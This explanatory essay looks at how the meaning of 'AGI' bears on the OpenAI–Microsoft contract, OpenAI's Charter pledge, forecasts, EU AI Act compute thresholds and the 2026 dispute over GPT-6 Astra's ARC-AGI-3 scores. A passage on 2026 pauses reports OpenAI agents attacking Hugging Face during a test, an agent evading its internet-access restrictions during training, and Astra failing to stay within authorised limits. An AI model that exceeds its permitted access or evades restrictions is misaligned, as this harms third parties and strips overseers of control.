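In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). Some of Microsoft's rights now lasted until a fixed date, while others would still end when AGI was reached. Six months later, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms with no reference to AGI.

| Right or payment | October 2025 | April 2026 |
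|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's access to models and products | Through 2032, including any AGI | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | OpenAI is winding it down |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

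The panel stopped OpenAI from deciding alone, which Nolan counts as a win for Microsoft. But outside experts need a definition even more than a board does, since a board at least knows what it meant. A panel of Chollet, Hendrycks and Norvig could have agreed about every test result and still split two to one over whether AGI had been achieved. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* said it was unclear how the panel would work or which definition it would use. In February 2026 the companies announced that the contractual definition had not changed, but the announcement Willison quotes doesn't give it.

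A lot of money would have depended on that vote. Reuters puts OpenAI's payments to Microsoft at about 20 per cent of its revenue. If OpenAI earned $60 billion a year from 2028 to 2030, a finding of AGI at the start of 2028 would have cost Microsoft three years of payments under the October terms, at $12 billion each, or $36 billion in total. Either company would probably have disputed a verdict that the experts had based on a phrase like "most economically valuable work".

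Late in 2025 Altman said on a podcast that "we built AGI", though people had hardly noticed and it hadn't changed the world much. He could use any meaning of AGI in conversation, but the contract required a formal declaration and the panel's agreement, so the payments to Microsoft continued.

The April 2026 agreement fixed the payments through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause had ended, and *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal*, a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, confirms it. Someone familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty". Microsoft no longer had to fear a declaration of AGI. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also said there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore", according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI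 Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, which cites Axios.

The companies had other reasons for the change besides trouble with the definition, and these may have mattered more. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft thought might breach their contract. OpenAI wanted other customers, and Microsoft wanted to know what it would receive and for how long. OpenAI was also preparing to go public, and Reuters points out that keeping or losing a fifth of its revenue would greatly affect its finances.

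Reuters compares the old clause with catastrophe bonds, which pay an insurer if a disaster happens. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders spent five years in court over what their bond covered. Such bonds have since moved towards triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a named place. Similarly, companies that buy experimental drugs sometimes make a payment depend on whether the US regulator approves the drug by a certain date.

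An observable trigger can miss what people care about. A slow storm may flood a town without ever reaching the agreed wind speed, and the insurer then collects nothing, even though the contract is clear. Fixed dates have the same drawback. The original licence was supposed to keep AGI from being just another product. A contract that runs through 2032 ended the companies' argument about the definition, but it can't serve that purpose, because Microsoft gets the models whatever they turn out to be.

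Another large contract may have used AGI as a trigger. In February 2026, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* relayed a report that Amazon would invest $15 billion in OpenAI immediately and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or went public. GeekWire's *How Amazon’s $50B OpenAI deal actually works* found that the official filings include a milestone that would oblige Amazon to pay, but its definition is blacked out. By the end of July, Amazon had invested all $50 billion, according to TMTPost's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*, a Chinese news report. The full investment doesn't show that OpenAI had reached the milestone, because Amazon could buy the remaining shares at any time.

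### The promise to help a rival

OpenAI's Charter pledges to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI and to help it instead, so when this duty applies depends on how AGI is defined. OpenAI left the details to be agreed case by case, but gave a typical condition, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

To apply the pledge, someone would have to define AGI and then estimate the probability that a rival will build it within two years. The choice of definition could easily change the estimate from 10 per cent to 90. They would also have to judge whether the rival was safety-conscious, and competitors may not judge each other generously. The pledge also applies only if a rival gets close "before we do", so it no longer required anything of OpenAI if Altman was right that the company had already built AGI.

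OpenAI repeated the commitment in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, describing it as a way to avoid racing with other organisations late in the development of AGI. In April 2026 it published new principles that don't mention stepping aside. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside. That goes further than the evidence, because the Charter was still on OpenAI's website two months later with the pledge intact. OpenAI also promises in the new principles to be transparent about "when, how, and why" its operating principles change, and dropping the pledge without announcing it would be inconsistent with that promise.

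The pledge therefore still stands on paper, but it's unclear whether it would affect what OpenAI did. OpenAI could work with other AGI projects on safety, as it foresees in the new principles, and still compete with them. A court could have interpreted the Microsoft contract and ordered one party to pay, but it's not obvious that any rival could sue over the Charter.

### How far wording moves a forecast

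Forecasters also need a definition, because without one, nobody can tell whether a prediction came true. The definition can affect a forecast more than anything the forecaster knows about AI.

The clearest example of a forecast that depends on a definition comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by AI Impacts, a research group (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). AI Impacts asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this an even chance by 2047. It asked others when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines could do each one better and more cheaply than human workers. For that question, the even-chance date was 2116.

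Those events should be nearly the same. A job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. Respondents to both questions were told to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines. Yet the forecasts are 69 years apart. The group asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have brought difficulties to mind. The gap is larger than the change in either forecast after a year of progress in AI. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast for tasks moved 13 years closer and the one for occupations 48 years closer.

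A precise definition helps only if people respond to its meaning rather than to how it sounds. Someone who quotes 2047 as the experts' date for AGI could have quoted 2116 from the same survey with about as much justification.

The forecasting site Metaculus uses lists of tests instead. Its question about the first "weakly general AI" requires a single system to pass a fairly easy kind of Turing test, score at least 90 per cent on a test of ambiguous pronouns, do better than three quarters of students on the maths section of an American college entrance exam, and learn to explore the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play. For the "first general AI system", the Turing test lasts two hours and includes images and sound, and the system must also answer questions in many academic subjects, solve programming problems and direct a robot that assembles a complicated model car.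 In July 2026, forecasters expected the first in August 2028 and the second in October 2032.

Much of the four-year gap probably comes from the requirement to assemble a model car. A language model could outperform every lawyer and programmer and still fail this definition because it lacked the dexterity to build the car. Passing an entrance exam is no longer difficult for language models, so forecasters who give the earlier date are partly predicting when somebody will decide to test one system on every task, including the Atari game, and announce the result.

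*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) uses a more demanding standard, under which AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050.

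The "if" matters. For someone who holds both of those median views, the chance of AGI by 2050 is

$$0.80\times0.50=0.40$$

or 40 per cent. That person thinks AGI will probably not have arrived by 2050, although headlines will give 2050 as their date. To find the year with an even chance overall, they would have to go further along their forecast, to the point where 62.5 per cent of the cases that arrive before 2100 have arrived.

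| Who made the forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | 2116 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes four tests, including an Atari game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes four harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
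| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

Wording explains only some of the differences, because different groups of people answered, and the AI researchers did so before most of the progress described in earlier sections. Only comparisons within one survey or one site come close to isolating the effect of the question.

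The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, instead forecasts an "automated coder", a system that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. The group chose this milestone because AI systems that did all the coding for AI research might speed up the research itself, which could bring later advances sooner. An automated coder might be bad at law or at assembling model cars, but that wouldn't slow it down. The milestone is also fairly close to what METR's time horizons measure, so the group can extend that trend towards it.

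Forecasters must still choose how long a horizon is long enough. Suppose a model has a horizon of 16 hours and the horizon doubles every four months, close to the rate the group estimated in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. If replacing the staff takes a horizon of one working month (167 hours), the model needs 3.4 doublings, or about 14 months. If it takes a working year (2,000 hours), the model needs seven doublings, or 28 months. Forecasters who define an automated coder differently can therefore give dates more than a year apart, and further apart if the doubling slows, but this difference is much smaller than the 69-year gap.

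### Rules written without the word

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates language models without mentioning AGI. It applies certain duties to any "general-purpose AI model", which it defines as a model that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition does not compare models with people, so a model can qualify even if it is worse than the average clerk at every one of those tasks, provided it is competent at enough of them.

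"Significant generality" is vague too, but officials have made it easier to apply. Guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive, suggest counting a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. They allow for exceptions, such as a model that can only transcribe speech, which is not general-purpose however much computing went into it.

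The Act adds stricter duties for models that pose "systemic risk", including testing them for dangerous behaviour and reporting serious incidents. Regulators presume that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at

$$C\approx6ND$$

where N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training text. A model with 100 billion adjustable numbers and 15 trillion tokens of text would need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the line. With 20 trillion tokens it would need 1.2 × 10^25 and be over it. A company can work this out before training starts, which it could never do for a duty that began at AGI.

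Computing power is only a stand-in for danger, since a company might get a small model to perform like a much larger one by training it on the larger one's answers. The Act therefore lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold, and lets a company argue that its model is harmless despite being above it. Both decisions are supposed to depend on whether the model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises as those models improve. People may disagree about particular cases, but they don't have to define human-level intelligence to decide them.

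### Thresholds and pauses

AI companies' own safety rules are narrower still. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was at this level, and paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. The version it later released publicly refuses advanced hacking requests.

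The possibility that Astra had reached the threshold was enough to stop work. That standard is sensible for a safety rule, because a false alarm delays work by a few weeks, while a missed danger could be disastrous. It would have been unacceptable in the Microsoft contract, because it would have let OpenAI stop paying when it "could not rule out" AGI.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use known types of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. CB-2 covers helping better-resourced groups develop new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, although without safeguards it "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

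Those two findings are only just consistent, and an outsider might reasonably ask how Anthropic tells them apart. "Significantly" is no more exact than "most" in the Charter. Even so, with a narrow threshold people know what evidence would help. Researchers can give a model to one group of biologists and not to another, much as Hong and colleagues did with novices. Such a trial would be little use for deciding whether Mythos 5 was AGI, because the model might be excellent at biology but unable to remember yesterday's conversation.

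The pauses later in 2026 didn't rely on a finding of AGI either. In August OpenAI announced that it had suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training, and OpenAI said it would pause other training and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

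In each case, people knew what had gone wrong and which activity to stop. A ruling on whether the models were AGI, whichever way it went, wouldn't have helped OpenAI find the restriction that had failed or made it safe to carry on. That is decent evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a declaration of AGI changes no decision, at least for decisions made after an accident. Planning ahead is harder. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work will be safe, before any large training run that it expects to improve a model's capabilities meaningfully. Altman thinks older frameworks concentrated too much on finished models. Someone at OpenAI has to decide what "meaningfully" means, but can do so by comparing the new model with the last one.

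These cases fit Aguilera Briones's point that a definition has to come first only when something depends on it, here a right, duty or forecast conditional on the term "AGI". A trusted authority's announcement that a model was AGI could have mattered to Microsoft's accountants in January 2026, but not in May. It would not change a company's duties under the EU's rules or Astra's cybersecurity rating. It could matter for OpenAI's pledge to help a rival if someone else owned the model.

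Even then, as Carnap's idea of explication suggests, the definition only has to suit the people using it. Microsoft and OpenAI could define AGI by profit without psychologists agreeing, and Metaculus can include an Atari game if its forecasters know it's there. Problems arise when someone applies a result based on one definition to another. An investor in early 2026 who used Metaculus's date for "weakly general AI" to estimate when OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would end would have valued the contract based partly on when a computer would get good at *Montezuma's Revenge*.

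## What was the dispute over GPT-6 Astra about?

In September 2026, OpenAI's president and the head of the chip maker Nvidia both announced that AGI had arrived, or was arriving, with OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft no longer mentioned AGI, so the announcements didn't change what OpenAI and Microsoft owed each other. But they started an argument in which almost everyone meant something different by AGI.

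### What Brockman and Huang said

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, spoke to reporters about the release of Astra on 3 September. He predicted that people would look back and ask when AGI was created, and added, "I think it might be about this model". He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes a blunter remark, "For me personally, I do think we're there." But he did not declare AGI on OpenAI's behalf, and Android Authority reports that he called AGI more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

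Brockman came closest to a definition in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. When the interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning, Brockman replied that what mattered was whether a system behaves as you would expect "a real AI" to, learning from its users and adapting to their needs. He considered it a detail whether the system stores memories in its network or writes them in a scratchpad. Learning from users can be tested, but "a real AI" is no clearer than "AGI". He also said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold, a claim that testing Astra alone can't refute.

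Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which made the chips OpenAI used to train Astra. On 6 September he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and promised 400,000 more chips. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026).

Huang's post didn't define AGI, so nobody can check its claim. He had also declared on a podcast in March that AGI had arrived, defining it then as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). If AGI had already arrived in March, Astra can't have brought it in September, so Huang either changed what he meant or announced the same event twice. He has an obvious commercial interest in the claim, though that doesn't make it false.

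### Games without instructions

The main evidence in Astra's favour was its result on ARC-AGI-3, a test that Brockman declared "saturated" on launch day. The test consists of small, unfamiliar puzzle games, such as a maze with guards and moving patrols. Nobody explains the rules, so the player has to explore, work out what the controls do, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. A system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, so a system that wins by trying everything scores lower.

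According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public played the games to provide a human baseline. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who finished it. An ordinary person would not necessarily score 100 per cent, even though people can solve every game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. This is plausible because the baseline excludes players who failed to finish a level, and about half of those who finished needed more actions than the median.

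### One model, two scores

Astra scored 62.7 per cent in ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent in its Provider Adapter harness. Both tests used the same games, which ARC Prize does not release to the public, but the harnesses differ in what they let the model remember.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface and carries forward only the notes that the model decides to keep, so the model loses the rest of its reasoning after each request. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

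OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. It found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 per cent to 38.3 per cent, and it produced roughly a sixth as much text.

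ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works out before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost to nearest $1,000, Standard | Cost to nearest $1,000, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
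| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Effort makes little difference with the adapter but a large difference in the Standard harness, presumably because the model there has to work out the game again from its notes at each step. The adapter runs also cost less at every effort level.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes a good case that the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent was unfair, because Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7 per cent with 7.8. But the title overstates the harness's role. Sol reached only 38.3 per cent when OpenAI gave it similar memory features, though this was on the public games, so the harness alone can't explain Astra's result. Both the model and the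 harness made a large difference. A good enough harness may also make up for a weaker model, since The Next Web reports that one built by Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 per cent to clearing every level.

### Which score to use

The Standard figure is more useful to a company choosing between Astra and a rival model to use in software it will write itself, because both models get the same interface and neither benefits from features designed by its own developer.

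The adapter figure is the better guide to what Astra can do inside ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming product, because OpenAI says that both products preserve reasoning and condense long conversations. The Next Web objects that an assembled system scored 99.9 per cent, while OpenAI is selling a model. That is partly true for developers who pay for direct access to the model, although they can switch on the same features. The objection doesn't apply to ChatGPT subscribers, who are buying the assembled system.

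The choice also affects whether Astra is AGI by the standard of ARC Prize, which built the test. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It thinks a future AGI should be able to solve these games in the Standard harness, which Astra did not do. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. That is an impressive result for learning efficiency, but only for a system that includes the adapter.

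A firm that wants its accounts reconciled can't rely on either figure. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize warns that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. Tests of other work gave a less exciting picture. The Next Web reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, gave Astra the same overall score as its predecessor on the index it was using at the launch. Astra had improved at long pieces of knowledge work and become worse at banking support. (Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt the index with harder tasks.)

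### The replies

ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do. In the same post, it said it was not claiming Astra was AGI, in line with its earlier warnings about high scores. According to Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop thinks the main gap is invention. Astra can pursue goals in an unfamiliar environment, but Knoop sees no evidence yet that it can come up with new concepts or research programmes.

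Gary Marcus called Huang's post "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". In Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, he lists ten requirements and says Astra meets one or two. Marcus drew up the list with Miles Brundage, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. The requirements include mastering a new video game within hours, laughing at the right moments in a film, and writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar.

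In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the business research firm Forrester objects that several of these tasks look more like superintelligence. That is a fair objection to the screenplay task, because Marcus had also helped write the definition published by Hendrycks and colleagues, which asks for the abilities of a well-educated adult, and very few well-educated adults could win an Oscar for writing. But nearly anyone can laugh at the right moment, so one very hard task doesn't put the whole list out of reach. Forrester concludes that Astra is AGI but only barely competent, and Marcus that it falls short of AGI, but they might be describing much the same performance.

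Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told the Australian magazine Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He thinks ARC-AGI-3 measures one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt to something new, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI because it is meant to be general.

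Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told the magazine that Astra has not achieved AGI on the public evidence, because no definition or measure is stable enough to judge it by. But that reason supports suspending judgement, since without a stable standard nobody can tell whether Astra has achieved AGI or not. She also objects to the economic definition in OpenAI's Charter, asking why paid work should set the standard when care, responsibility and ethical judgement also matter.

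Shortly before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast. He thought it was "sort of" here but said that declaring it would have no significance. Walsh agreed about the term but suspected that it mattered to OpenAI because the company needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society, a scholarly body with its own conference and journal, compared Astra with the tests for AGI that researchers have proposed. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, published on 10 September 2026, notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

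Astra's test results vary widely. The Society cites the two ARC-AGI-3 scores along with figures that OpenAI reported, including 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard maths problems, and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model uses a computer. On AutomationBench it scored only 41.4 per cent. Most of these tests have no agreed pass mark for AGI, so a high score doesn't show that Astra meets a definition of it. The Marcus and Brundage list does have a pass mark, which is at least eight of its ten tasks. By Marcus's count Astra falls far short of that, although he is not a neutral judge.

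For two older tests, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test, the Society relies on results from earlier GPT models. A system passes the Lovelace test if it creates something that its designers can't account for. Those results are a reasonable basis for a guess about Astra, but new models sometimes do worse than earlier ones at some tasks, as Astra did at banking support.

The Society acknowledges that nobody has directly tested Astra on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. Some of the proposals it lists are for robots, such as Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine has to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. Astra couldn't attempt this unless someone connected it to a body.

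The Society also warns against crediting Astra with what other systems have done. OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and OpenAI used Astra to formalise and check it. The proof might be good evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it is much weaker evidence of what the model available to its customers can do.

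The Society has a stake in the argument because it has "AGI" in its name and would lose some standing if people dropped the term or let companies decide what it means. It benefits when AGI is treated as a question for researchers to settle with tests. However, its stake doesn't obviously give it a reason to prefer either answer about Astra, and most of the evidence it cites is public.

### The same claims without the word

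The elimination test bars the disputed word and looks for a disagreement that survives. Here are the main claims, with a restatement of each:

| Claim | Without "AGI" | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman: "we are now in the AGI era" | People will later date a major change in work and institutions to about 2026 | A factual question about the future |
| Huang: "AGI has arrived" | In his March sense, Astra can create a company worth $1 billion | A factual question, but nothing at all if he has abandoned that definition |
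| Brockman: how a system remembers is a detail | With only written notes to rely on, Astra can get better at a job over several weeks, as a person would | A factual question about learning from experience |
| The economist Basil Halperin: "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI" | Current models can't finish long jobs without supervision | A factual question about reliability |
| Walsh: Astra hasn't matched human abilities | Astra fails at simple things that eight-year-olds can do | A factual question |
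| Marcus: Astra "still falls short" | Astra can do at most two of the ten tasks on his list | A factual question about each task, and a choice of word about whether the list defines AGI |
| Knoop: there isn't enough evidence to call Astra AGI | Nobody has shown that Astra can invent important new concepts | A factual question about invention |
| The Next Web: the "AGI number" came from a harness | Astra scores far higher when software preserves its reasoning | A choice of word about whether "Astra" includes that software |
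| Supporters of the coffee test: AGI must handle physical tasks | Astra can't make coffee without a robot | A choice of word |
| Johnson: economic value is the wrong threshold | Society should also value care and ethical judgement | A value judgement |

A factual question in the last column is a disagreement only if people answer it differently. Walsh and Brockman may not disagree about Astra. Walsh doubts that it has matched all human cognitive abilities, but Brockman spoke of crossing "most people's" threshold, and he could accept that an eight-year-old beats Astra at something. In that case, they are arguing only about words. But if Brockman expects Walsh to lose his bet, they disagree about the facts.

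Both sides already accept the factual part of several other arguments. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to take in the whole internet. OpenAI would hardly deny that its model was trained on far more text than any person has read. Bach and OpenAI could still disagree about whether training on so much text disqualifies a system.

Halperin's claim is different, because an OpenAI customer and an OpenAI salesman could easily disagree about it. Roytburg reports that he asked GPT-5.6 to move his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify. It finished the job, but he had to "sit there babysitting it for three hours". The story isn't evidence about Astra, since he used a different model, and one chore is a very small sample.

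### What an experiment could settle

The disagreement about learning would be one of the most useful to test, because it affects what an employer could do with Astra. Researchers could invent rules for an insurance office that no person or model had seen before. Forty recruits and forty copies of Astra would each process claims for four weeks and get the same corrections at the end of every day. Half the copies would keep their notes overnight, and the other half would start each morning with nothing.

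The researchers should measure how much each group improves as well as how many mistakes it makes. Suppose the recruits' error rate falls steadily from 30 per cent to 8 per cent, while the copies with notes start at 10 per cent and stay there. Astra would make fewer mistakes over the month but would have learned nothing. If the copies with notes fell to 3 per cent while the copies without notes stayed at 10, the notes would be working as Brockman says they can. A critic could still refuse to call that learning, but the disagreement would then be about what the word means.

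To test reliability, researchers could repeat Halperin's chore on a larger scale. They would ask 200 people for a computer job that normally takes them about three hours, and randomly assign each job to Astra or a hired assistant. For half the jobs in each group, nobody could help, and the researchers would count how many were done correctly. For the other half, the person who supplied the job could step in, and the researchers would record how many minutes of that person's attention it took. A customer who spends three hours supervising to save three hours of work gains very little, even if every job succeeds.

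Walsh's bet is easy to test but also rather easy for him to win. Suppose researchers collect 1,000 tasks that almost every eight-year-old can do, and Astra has a 99.5 per cent chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. The chance that it fails at least one is

$$1-0.995^{1000}\approx0.993$$

or more than 99 per cent. Walsh would almost certainly keep his hat dry against a system that was right 199 times out of 200. It would be more informative to fix the tasks in advance, give them to a group of children as well, and compare how many each side fails and which ones.

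Invention is much harder to test. Bauschard describes a thought experiment by Demis Hassabis, in which developers train a system only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it comes up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. This wouldn't work with Astra, whose training data presumably includes many accounts of relativity. It would also be a harsh standard for people, since only Einstein came up with the theory. More practically, researchers could ask models and doctoral students for new research questions in the same field, hide who wrote which, and have specialists decide which ones to pursue. They would then have to wait a few years to see which questions produced useful results.

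Huang's March definition is hard to test by experiment. If a thousand copies of Astra each tried to start a company and one became worth $1 billion, it would be hard to separate the model's ability from luck and from the help of the people who signed the contracts. Gil Luria, an analyst, thinks Astra could build such a company in theory, but he told Roytburg that the idea remains "a hypothetical" until somebody sees one.

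No experiment can yet show whether 2026 began a new era, but financial markets give some idea of what investors expect. Share prices are hard to interpret. On the first trading day after Huang's post, Nvidia's shares fell 2 per cent, while those of CoreWeave, a computing company closely tied to OpenAI, rose 15 per cent. Halperin prefers real interest rates, which are adjusted for inflation. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of expected economic growth should add about a point to real rates, so if investors expected growth of 10 per cent a year, real rates would be near 10 per cent.

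Real rates have risen by three or four percentage points since 2021, which Halperin attributes partly to spending on data centres, but Astra added little to the rise. He also cites a finding by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi that yields on long-term US government bonds have fallen on average by more than a tenth of a point around major model releases. He thinks this suggests the releases disappointed investors. That is a reasonable interpretation, but yields also fall when frightened investors buy government bonds for safety, and a model that can break into well-protected computer systems might frighten them.
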